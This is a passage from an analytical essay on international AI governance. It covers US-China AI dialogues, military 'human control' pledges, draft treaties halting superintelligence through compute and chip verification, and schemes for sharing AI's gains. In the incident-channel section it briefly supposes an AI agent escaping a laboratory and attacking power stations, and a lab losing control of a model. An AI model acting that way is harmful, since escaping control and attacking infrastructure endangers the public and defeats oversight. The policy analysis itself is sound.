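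The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both are limited to non-military uses of AI, and governments use the dialogue to exchange views, not to negotiate binding rules. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

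*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It would give China a leading role in a body that Washington could not block. China has looked for partners mainly in poorer countries. According to Asia Times, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Such a group might set rules for countries that use Chinese models, but it has no power over the American companies at the frontier.

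So no forum has become the one where states expect to settle AI rules. The United States stays away from the forums with the widest membership, and China is not a member of the one that does the most technical work.

### What a scientific report can and cannot do

After Bletchley, governments commissioned independent experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, to review the evidence. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated experts to advise the writers. The report describes risks and possible safeguards but does not recommend policies.

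A report of this kind can create common knowledge, as the cook did by announcing that somebody had a messy face. Officials in many countries may already have read studies showing that AI models can help with cyberattacks. Once they all receive the same public report from a panel they helped choose, each also knows that the others have been told.

A shared report can matter a great deal when two governments disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is low may race no matter what its rival does. If the report persuaded both sides that the risk was high enough, each would have reason to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. But they would still have to agree on what holding back meant. One might want months of testing before each release and the other a cap on computing power, and a report that recommended neither wouldn't help them choose. They might even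 draw opposite lessons from the same finding. Evidence that AI can help design a biological weapon might lead one government to propose limits and the other to speed up its work on defences.

A report can also make uncertainty common knowledge. The 2025 edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI systems. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation can collapse when people don't know where the danger begins.

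Governments can also disown what the experts write, since they don't approve the text. Delegates to the UN's climate panel, by contrast, approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and lets any government try to soften the wording, but no government can easily claim afterwards that it never accepted the findings. The American decision not to back the 2026 AI report weakened it because other governments couldn't assume that Washington agreed with the findings.

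### One central body or many

The best known argument about how to organise international AI governance predates the summits. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at earlier international bodies and found reasons both for and against centralising.

Their strongest argument for a central body is that it has more influence. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without such a body, separate agreements can work against each other. Members of the Montreal Protocol replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut such gases. The members did not agree on an amendment to address this until 2016. Attending many forums also costs more than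 attending one, which in practice excludes poorer countries and campaign groups.

The main argument against a central body is that such bodies are slow to set up and hard to fix. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38%. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it survives without achieving anything, it can block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than having many bodies, and that much depends on the details.

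They also say that an agreement can seldom have both many members and strict rules, a dilemma that fits the record of the AI summits. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still withdrew.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer many overlapping forums. They argue that AI changes too fast for any single body to keep up. They compare the forums to the internet, which has no central authority and can send traffic another way if one route fails. Loosely connected technical organisations have kept it running for decades. Some forums will duplicate others, but governments can treat them as experiments and build on the ones that succeed. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie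 Endowment reached a similar conclusion in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expect a patchwork of institutions with different members and tasks.

Suppose five forums each have a 20% chance of producing a workable rule for testing dangerous models, and that they succeed or fail independently. There is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed, which supports the case for many forums. But there is also a 26% chance that two or more will succeed and produce different rules, and each government would then favour the one that suited it. The chance of getting exactly one rule is 41%, so a single body would need at least a 41% chance of success to do as well.

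However, the forums are not really independent. A testing rule that Washington or Beijing rejects in one forum will probably fail in the others for the same reason, so adding forums raises the odds less than calculated. Kerry and colleagues accept this for military AI, where they think no broader consensus is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

Many forums can coexist with little harm if they do different things. An expert panel can assess evidence while testing institutes develop measurements and the United States and China discuss limits. The danger is in forums competing to do the same job. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both now review the science of AI. If they disagree about a risk, a government can cite whichever report better justifies doing less.

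### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. They have since agreed on a few sentences of text. Leaders and officials have described these later agreements in more generous terms than the published texts use.

| Meeting | In the published texts | In remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
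| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A relationship of "strategic stability" | A Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | China's account quotes Xi's call for human control but reports no agreement on AI | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions |

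The Lima statement is the firmest of these because both governments published it in nearly the same words, so each could be sure what the other had endorsed.

The May meeting went less well in this respect. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the promise of AI talks came in answer to a question at a press briefing, days after Trump had gone home. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their accounts and finds that Washington was promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help two leaders get through a summit, but it doesn't help either side predict what the other will do.

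The American and Chinese texts from September largely match, but they give the talks different names. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both in almost the same terms. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue and doesn't mention the change.

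People who want to ban superintelligence use the term much more narrowly than the American government now does. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it. Negotiators who want to limit superintelligence will first have to say which meaning they intend.

Expectations for the September summit had been low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that China also wanted to leave AI alone. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judges that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Some analysts still welcomed the emphasis on regular contact between officials, which may outlast the two leaders' friendship.

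### What the incident channel could do

An incident channel would be most valuable alongside an agreement that somebody might break. In the earlier example of compliance, a 20% chance of a false accusation raised the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 33% to 47%. If calling the other side before reacting cut that chance to 5%, the rate would fall to 37%. The channel could also help without any agreement. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American power stations, a prompt call might stop the US government from treating the attack as an act of war.

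Both sides would need to know when to call, and Stan notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. American negotiators had proposed covering incidents that threaten national security. That would probably include an AI agent that broke into a foreign government's network. It is less clear whether it would include criminals using a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, or a laboratory that lost control of a model for an hour and then recovered it. Each government would like to hear about the other's near misses but has reasons not to report its own.

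A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

On 10 November 2026, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing them would be useful even between rivals, since neither gains much if the other releases a model that helps terrorists. It would also give the two sides some practice at agreeing on what a test result means. But methods that find a model's weaknesses can also help an attacker, so each side may hold back its best ones.

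### Is "human control" precise enough?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, quotes Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view and doesn't mention military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

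The next day, Bessent described an agreement that the Chinese account does not contain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from one interview:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

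The first version covers every decision, down to a single drone choosing a target. The third would allow an AI system to choose every target once a general had ordered the operation. A Chinese or American officer who wanted to follow the agreement would not know which version to follow. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

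"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has less than 90 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours. The officer is involved in every decision but may do little more than press a button.

The two countries' past positions suggest that they would interpret the phrase differently. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In 2018, China told a UN meeting that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and the definition would exclude a drone that hunts people on its own but has an off switch.

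Rivals can agree on a more precise rule. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Captains on both sides could tell whether a ship was keeping to the rule. But with AI, the decision happens inside a command centre that the other side can't see, and engineers could remove the need for human approval with a software update that takes minutes.

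The Lima statement on nuclear weapons does better because it covers one rare and momentous decision. It is no easier to check, but neither government has much reason to break it, since leaders generally want to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war, whatever their rivals do. This makes the statement believable but also limits what it adds. It also doesn't cover the advice leaders act on. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, but may in practice be relying on the system's judgment.

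Autonomy in ordinary combat is more tempting. A drone that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't, especially if the enemy jams its radio link. If that advantage is large enough, each army will want autonomous weapons whatever the other does, and a vague promise can't change that. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. But in the same interview he said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department had also tightened controls on China's access to AI chips, including those Chinese firms rent abroad.

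Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments published one sentence on military AI, in the same words as in Lima, it would do more to establish what each side expects of the other than another set of interviews.

### Two proposals for a binding deal

Some researchers think the two countries need a treaty that goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to superintelligence development. They expect the halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models in the meantime.

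The draft sets two computing thresholds for new training runs:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was already public when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

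Verification would start with AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and the coalition would track every new one from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what the chips were doing.

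The limit on chips supports the limit on training, as a rough calculation shows. If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group could therefore break the lower threshold but would have great trouble breaking the upper one.

The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would weaken the thresholds. It would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover secret projects. Countries that refused to take part could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their AI projects if necessary.

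The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. The council's small size would avoid some of the slowness that Cihon and colleagues found in large organisations. If each member has a 98% chance of accepting a change to the thresholds, the chance that both accept it is 96%, compared with 43% for all 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Other countries would have to accept rules they had little part in making.

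The AI Futures Project has proposed its own binding deal, called Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research used the same name in a 2025 essay for a scenario in which governments find the will for a strong international agreement. In that scenario, they largely stop racing and slow AI development for perhaps ten years while investing heavily in safety.

A managed slowdown is in one way harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors have to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones, which means learning more about how each side trains its models. But both countries give up less under a slowdown, so they have less reason to cheat.

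### Unverifiable or undesirable

Critics of such a treaty doubt that anyone could verify it. A government could spread its chips over many small sites, each within the limit of 16. A hundred such sites could hold 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices. Together, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days, or somewhat longer because connections between distant sites are slow.

But more sites mean more chances of discovery. In the earlier example, a state that valued undetected cheating at 20 was deterred only if the chance of detection was above 89%. With 100 independent sites, inspectors would reach that level if they had a little over a 2% chance of finding each one. A government that hid all its chips on military bases would be harder to catch, because inspectors who could not enter one base probably could not enter the others.

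Secret work on algorithms would be even harder to detect. The draft relies on people being willing to talk about it, which is much riskier in some countries than in others. American export controls also complicate the declaration of chips, because a Chinese company that has smuggled in restricted chips will not want to say where they are, so the United States might have to offer an amnesty before China could declare all its chips.

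Others would oppose the treaty even if it could be verified. Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of its drawbacks. People would go without new benefits from AI, industry and investors would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. The United States would also give up its lead, which Bessent regards as its best protection. Someone who thinks the danger is small will see little reason to accept these drawbacks. Kratsios has said that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". The treaty would also give the American and Chinese governments great power over everyone else's computers, with few checks on how they used it.

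Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts consider realistic, would far exceed the risk governments accept from other technologies. They also argue that a treaty would carry less risk of authoritarian rule than the current race. Many officials don't share the estimates behind these arguments, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

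Proposing talks can make a country look weak. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If each side sees an offer of restraint as a sign of weakness, the side that receives an offer may press on, and the other side will hesitate to make one.

Verification gets harder the longer governments wait, because chips spread and training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues therefore propose building up to the full agreement in stages. The two governments could begin with steps that are useful even if no treaty follows, such as keeping records of where large groups of AI chips are.

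## Sharing the gains from AI

A treaty between the United States and China would limit what every other country could do with AI, and those countries would want something in return. One possible offer is benefit sharing, which would give people or countries outside the leading developers part of AI's gains.

Unlike a rule that prevents a catastrophe, which protects everyone, any rule for dividing gains favours someone. Krasner found with communications that countries can all want a rule and still fight over which one. In the experiments described earlier, a difference of ten cents was enough to disrupt coordination.

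Timing also makes promises to share the gains harder to enforce than agreements on restraint. A company that breaks an agreement on restraint has to fear that its rivals will start racing again, while one that has already won the race has less to fear from the people it promised to pay. Those people will notice at once if the money doesn't arrive, but they may have no way to respond.

### Which divisions stand out

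Most of Schelling's respondents divided $100 into two equal piles. Countries have very different populations, though, so equal shares could mean the same amount for each country or for each person. Other familiar rules give more to those who need more or to those who contributed more. The table applies four rules to an imaginary $100 billion fund, using approximate figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Rule | United States | India | Tuvalu |
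|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the 193 UN members | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Equal shares for each person | $4 billion | $18 billion | $0.1 million |
| Equal shares for each person living on under $3 a day | Under $1 billion | $9 billion | Almost nothing |
| In proportion to the size of the economy | $26 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.06 million |

Each of these countries does best under a different rule, and two of the three could call their favourite rule "equal shares".

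People often settle on proportional shares when everyone has a recorded claim. In a 2010 experiment by Carmen Herrero, Juan Moreno-Ternero and Giovanni Ponti, players had to agree on a rule for dividing a sum of money too small to cover everyone's claims. Most chose payments in proportion to the claims over equal payments or equal losses, especially when the experimenters described the situation as a bankruptcy. However, nobody has recorded what each country contributed to AI.

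Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their arguments point towards different rules for sharing the gains. An argument from human rights favours the poorest, and loses its force once people's basic needs are met. Another argument, that the country a person is born in is a matter of luck, points towards more equal shares. A further argument is that inventors draw on knowledge built up by people all over the world, which would make almost everyone a contributor. Governments that accepted all of these arguments would still have to choose a formula.

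An existing formula can save governments the trouble of negotiating a new one. In 2021, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created $650 billion in reserves to help its members through the pandemic and divided them according to existing quotas, which depend largely on the size of each member's economy. Governments needed only a few months to agree, but low-income countries got about $21 billion, or 3%. A quick agreement on AI's gains might likewise favour countries that are already rich.

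### Promising before anyone has won

Dafoe gave three reasons why it may be easier to commit early to sharing wealth. People care less about money they might receive in the distant future, extra money matters less to someone who is already very rich, and nobody yet knows who will have the wealth.

Suppose that ten companies are equally likely to earn a windfall of $1 trillion in 20 years, and that each promises to give away a fifth of it. If they discount future money by 10% a year, the promise costs each company about $3 billion in today's terms. If one company then pulls ahead and has a 40% chance of earning the windfall in three years, the same promise costs it about $60 billion. The companies that have fallen behind can still promise cheaply, but their promises are worth little because they are less likely to earn the windfall.

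OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' profits. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020, *The Windfall Clause*). A non-profit would receive the rest. If a $10 million investment had grown to $5 billion, $4 billion of that would have gone to the non-profit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) noted reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company instead. That stake may be worth more than the old arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but probably much less if it earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

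The case supports Dafoe's claim that early promises are easier to make, but also shows that a company can revise a promise when it becomes expensive. In 2026, the leading American companies still can't be sure which of them will win, so each might gain from a mutual promise to share. Countries face much less uncertainty because the frontier companies are mostly American, with Chinese ones close behind. A promise from Kenya or Portugal to share its AI windfall would therefore offer the United States almost nothing.

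### Four earlier attempts to share

**Foreign aid.** In 1970, the UN General Assembly urged rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donors exceeded that level in 2023. Together, the donors gave $223 billion, or about 0.37% of their national income. Giving 0.7% would have meant about $420 billion. Britain wrote the target into law in 2015, but the law only requires ministers to explain themselves to Parliament if they miss it. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would fall to 0.3% by 2027.

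The reasoning behind the number has also weakened. When Michael Clemens and Todd Moss repeated the original calculation with newer data in 2005, they found that the poorest countries needed only 0.01% of rich countries' income. Campaigners kept using 0.7% because everyone knew it. The target makes it easy to see which donors fall short, but donors lose little by missing it and have no reason to expect others to meet it.

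**Seabed minerals.** In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to everyone. He estimated that its resources could bring in about $6 billion a year by 1975. In 1970, the General Assembly declared the seabed the "common heritage of mankind", with no votes against.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention turned this phrase into detailed rules. A mining company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority would keep one for its own mining enterprise or for developing countries. Children share a cake in a similar way when one cuts and the other chooses. Companies also had to pay $1 million a year, sell their technology to the enterprise on fair terms, and hand over as much as 70% of the most profitable part of their proceeds.

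The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries stayed out too. In 1994, governments rewrote the terms to win them over. They dropped the compulsory technology sales, the limits on production and the original payment schedule, and reserved a seat on the authority's council for the world's largest economy. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still did not. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. Nobody had yet begun commercial mining there, so there had been no profits to share.

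The declaration was easy to support in 1970 because it did not specify who would pay. Once governments specified the payments, the countries with the best mining technology got better terms by staying out. The leading AI countries could do the same with an agreement on sharing AI's gains.

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay a minimum tax of 15% on their profits wherever they earn them. The Biden administration had first suggested 21%. Ireland, which charged 12.5%, insisted on removing "at least" from a draft that set the rate at "at least 15%".

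The agreement gave countries a reason to take part. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, its home country can collect the $10 million needed to reach the 15% minimum. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country gains little by refusing to join, since the company will pay the $10 million anyway, so it may as well collect the money itself. Dozens of countries, including the members of the European Union, have adopted the tax.

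In 2025, Trump rejected the agreement, and Congress considered punitive taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied it to American firms. The other G7 members gave way that June. The United States argued that its own minimum tax served a similar purpose, and in January 2026 the 147 countries and territories in the wider talks accepted an exemption for multinationals based there. Other countries can no longer top up the tax these companies pay elsewhere, but they can still apply a 15% minimum to profits earned within their own borders. The governments plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

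The tax spread because staying out was unprofitable, but the United States was powerful enough to make the others change the rules. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the exemption covers many of the companies whose profits an AI tax would need to reach.

**Covid vaccines.** COVAX, an international programme begun in 2020, was supposed to buy vaccines for the whole world. It would first give each country doses in proportion to its population, until every country had enough for 20% of its people. A single percentage was easy to agree on, although some ethicists objected that this ignored need, because the virus was killing many more people in some countries than in others.

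Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so even rich countries had a reason to pool their orders through COVAX. But they could also insure themselves by ordering several vaccines separately. If each vaccine had a 50% chance of working, a government that ordered four would have a 94% chance of getting at least one that worked. By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, and rich countries with 14% of the world's population held 51% of them. COVAX had to wait for doses, and the wait grew longer in 2021 when India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier. By the end of that year, COVAX had delivered fewer than 1 billion of the 2 billion doses it had planned, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

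Uncertainty therefore did not make the richest countries depend on the common pool. If they expect AI to be scarce, they may again first reserve what they need, this time by building their own data centres or signing long contracts for computing power.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped it could become a "concrete focal point" for renegotiating the social contract before advanced AI arrives, when calm discussion would be easier. In their illustrative version, the amount a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of world economic output.

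| Part of the company's profits | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

They work through the case of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume that world output is $268 trillion:

- It owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
- It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion.
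- It owes 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. The higher rates apply only to the profits within each bracket, so the company always keeps more money by earning more.

A company with more ordinary success would owe very little. If world output is about $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would owe 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million. A company that doesn't expect to dominate the world economy could therefore sign the clause expecting to owe little, so its signature would be weak evidence of its intentions.

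The legal argument also depends on the low expected cost. American company directors must act in the company's interests, and courts have used 10% of taxable income as a guide to whether a donation is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can legally sign because a windfall is unlikely and the company gains goodwill immediately. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so a leading company may find the clause hardest to sign when it matters most.

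The clause also leaves open how to divide the money. O'Keefe and colleagues consider equal shares for each country, shares based on population, and larger shares for poorer countries, but they don't choose among them. Companies could sign before the division is decided, but the recipients would eventually have to agree on one.

### Access to models and computing power

Countries might prefer access to AI itself over money. Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing the resources used to build AI, such as chips and data, from sharing access to finished models. They estimated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 17% of average monthly income per person in Ethiopia. Prices were already falling fast, and people in most countries could download good models for free. Companies may therefore spread much of AI's benefit without any agreement, although about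 a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would pool money from governments to buy or build AI systems and distribute them to places that companies neglect. Existing efforts are small. In 2024, the United States and its partners pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI, which is about 14 cents for each of the world's nearly 700 million extremely poor people.

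Promises of access are harder to check than promises of money. A company could claim to have provided access by offering an old model, a slow service or a few free accounts. An agreement would have to specify which models it covers, how quickly they must become available and what they may cost.

### Public wealth funds and capital accounts

Most proposals American politicians and companies made in 2026 would share AI's gains among Americans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to a fund that would pay returns to citizens. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

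Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a much larger fund. It would hold a 50% stake in the major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). A half share is easy for voters to remember. In one survey, 69% of respondents supported moving 50% of AI companies' stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

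If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would distribute $280 billion. That would be about $800 for each American, or $34 for each person in the world. If the same companies donated 5% of their shares, each American would get about $80.

Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually support sovereign wealth funds, such as oil in Norway and Alaska. Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

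Public ownership could also make restraint more expensive for the government. If a rule that slowed AI development cut the companies' value by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. But a government that owned half the shares might be able to demand caution from inside the companies.

Anthropic prefers to start with individual accounts. The American government already deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, in accounts that can hold only index funds. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recommends making these accounts permanent, extending them in stages to all working-age adults and letting them hold shares in AI companies. At 7% annual growth, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years. Anthropic admits that such accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

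The framework ties other measures to the unemployment rate, which Anthropic chose partly because it is widely understood and regularly measured:

1. At about 5%, the government would expand the accounts and help workers retrain.
2. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support workers in the hardest-hit industries.
3. Above historical peaks, it would need new taxes and ways of sharing wealth, perhaps including a basic income or a wealth fund.

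Agreeing on triggers in advance could make a response more predictable. But Anthropic gives no figure for the third level, and American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 but only 14.8% in 2020. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that level, although it is willing to pay its fair share. Because wages could collapse while unemployment stays low, Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and workers' share of national income.

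Few of these promises would bind anyone in December 2026:

| Arrangement | Who would benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone | Binding on a company that signs, but no leading company has |
| OpenAI's profit cap | A non-profit with a worldwide mission | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's donation of shares | Americans | Reported proposal |
| Sanders's 50% fund | Americans | Bill, not law |
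| Accounts for newborn children | American children | Law, but without direct stakes in AI companies |
| Anthropic's expanded accounts | Americans | Recommendation |
| Anthropic's $350 million for research and fellowships | Mostly Americans | Company commitment |

Amodei's company describes the principles behind its framework as global, but the framework doesn't commit it to paying anything abroad.

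### Can benefits buy restraint?

Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could receive AI's benefits on condition that they follow international safety rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes also giving countries that join a single international AI project some influence over what it builds. Payments under the Montreal Protocol helped bring China and India into the agreement, but neither country had to give up a chance of dominating the world.

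The better a country's chance of winning the AI race, the more it must be offered to give up its own programme. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a country and that competing costs 3. A country with a 5% chance of winning values its programme at 5 − 3 = 2, so it should give it up for benefits worth 4 if it is more than 50% confident of receiving them. A country with a 40% chance values its programme at 37, so the same offer won't persuade it even if it is certain of receiving the benefits.

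Benefit sharing therefore suits countries far behind in AI better than it suits China. Restraint by those countries still matters, because a developer could move its data centres to a country without rules, and cheaper training may eventually allow many countries to build dangerous models.

Sharing capability can undermine the bargain. If access to chips and training methods raised the first country's chance of winning from 5% to 15%, its programme would be worth 12, and benefits worth 4 would no longer persuade it to stop. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology intensifies a race in this way. They also warn that wider access could help people misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons.

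Nuclear technology provides a precedent for sharing the gains from AI. Under its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States helped other countries use nuclear energy peacefully. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor from Canada that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

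The leading countries could reduce this danger by sharing money, medicines or supervised access to models that stay on their own computers. But a provider that can cut off dangerous users could also use that power against a government whose votes it dislikes. If the first country thought there was only a 40% chance that its access would last, the offer of 4 would be worth 1.6, less than its own programme. Losing the service could also leave countries that depended on it worse off than if they had never had it.

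A promise to share the gains from AI would be more credible if the leader couldn't easily take the money back. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund that a group of governments would use to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The recipients would have a stake before anyone had won the AI race, although the companies' home government could still tax or block the payments.

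Leading countries could back these offers by threatening, as described earlier, to withhold trade and chips from countries outside an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a version that covers trade in AI products. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that restricting chips would work only while the United States and its partners lead in making them. These countries can therefore offer more in return for restraint now than they could once other countries can make their own chips.
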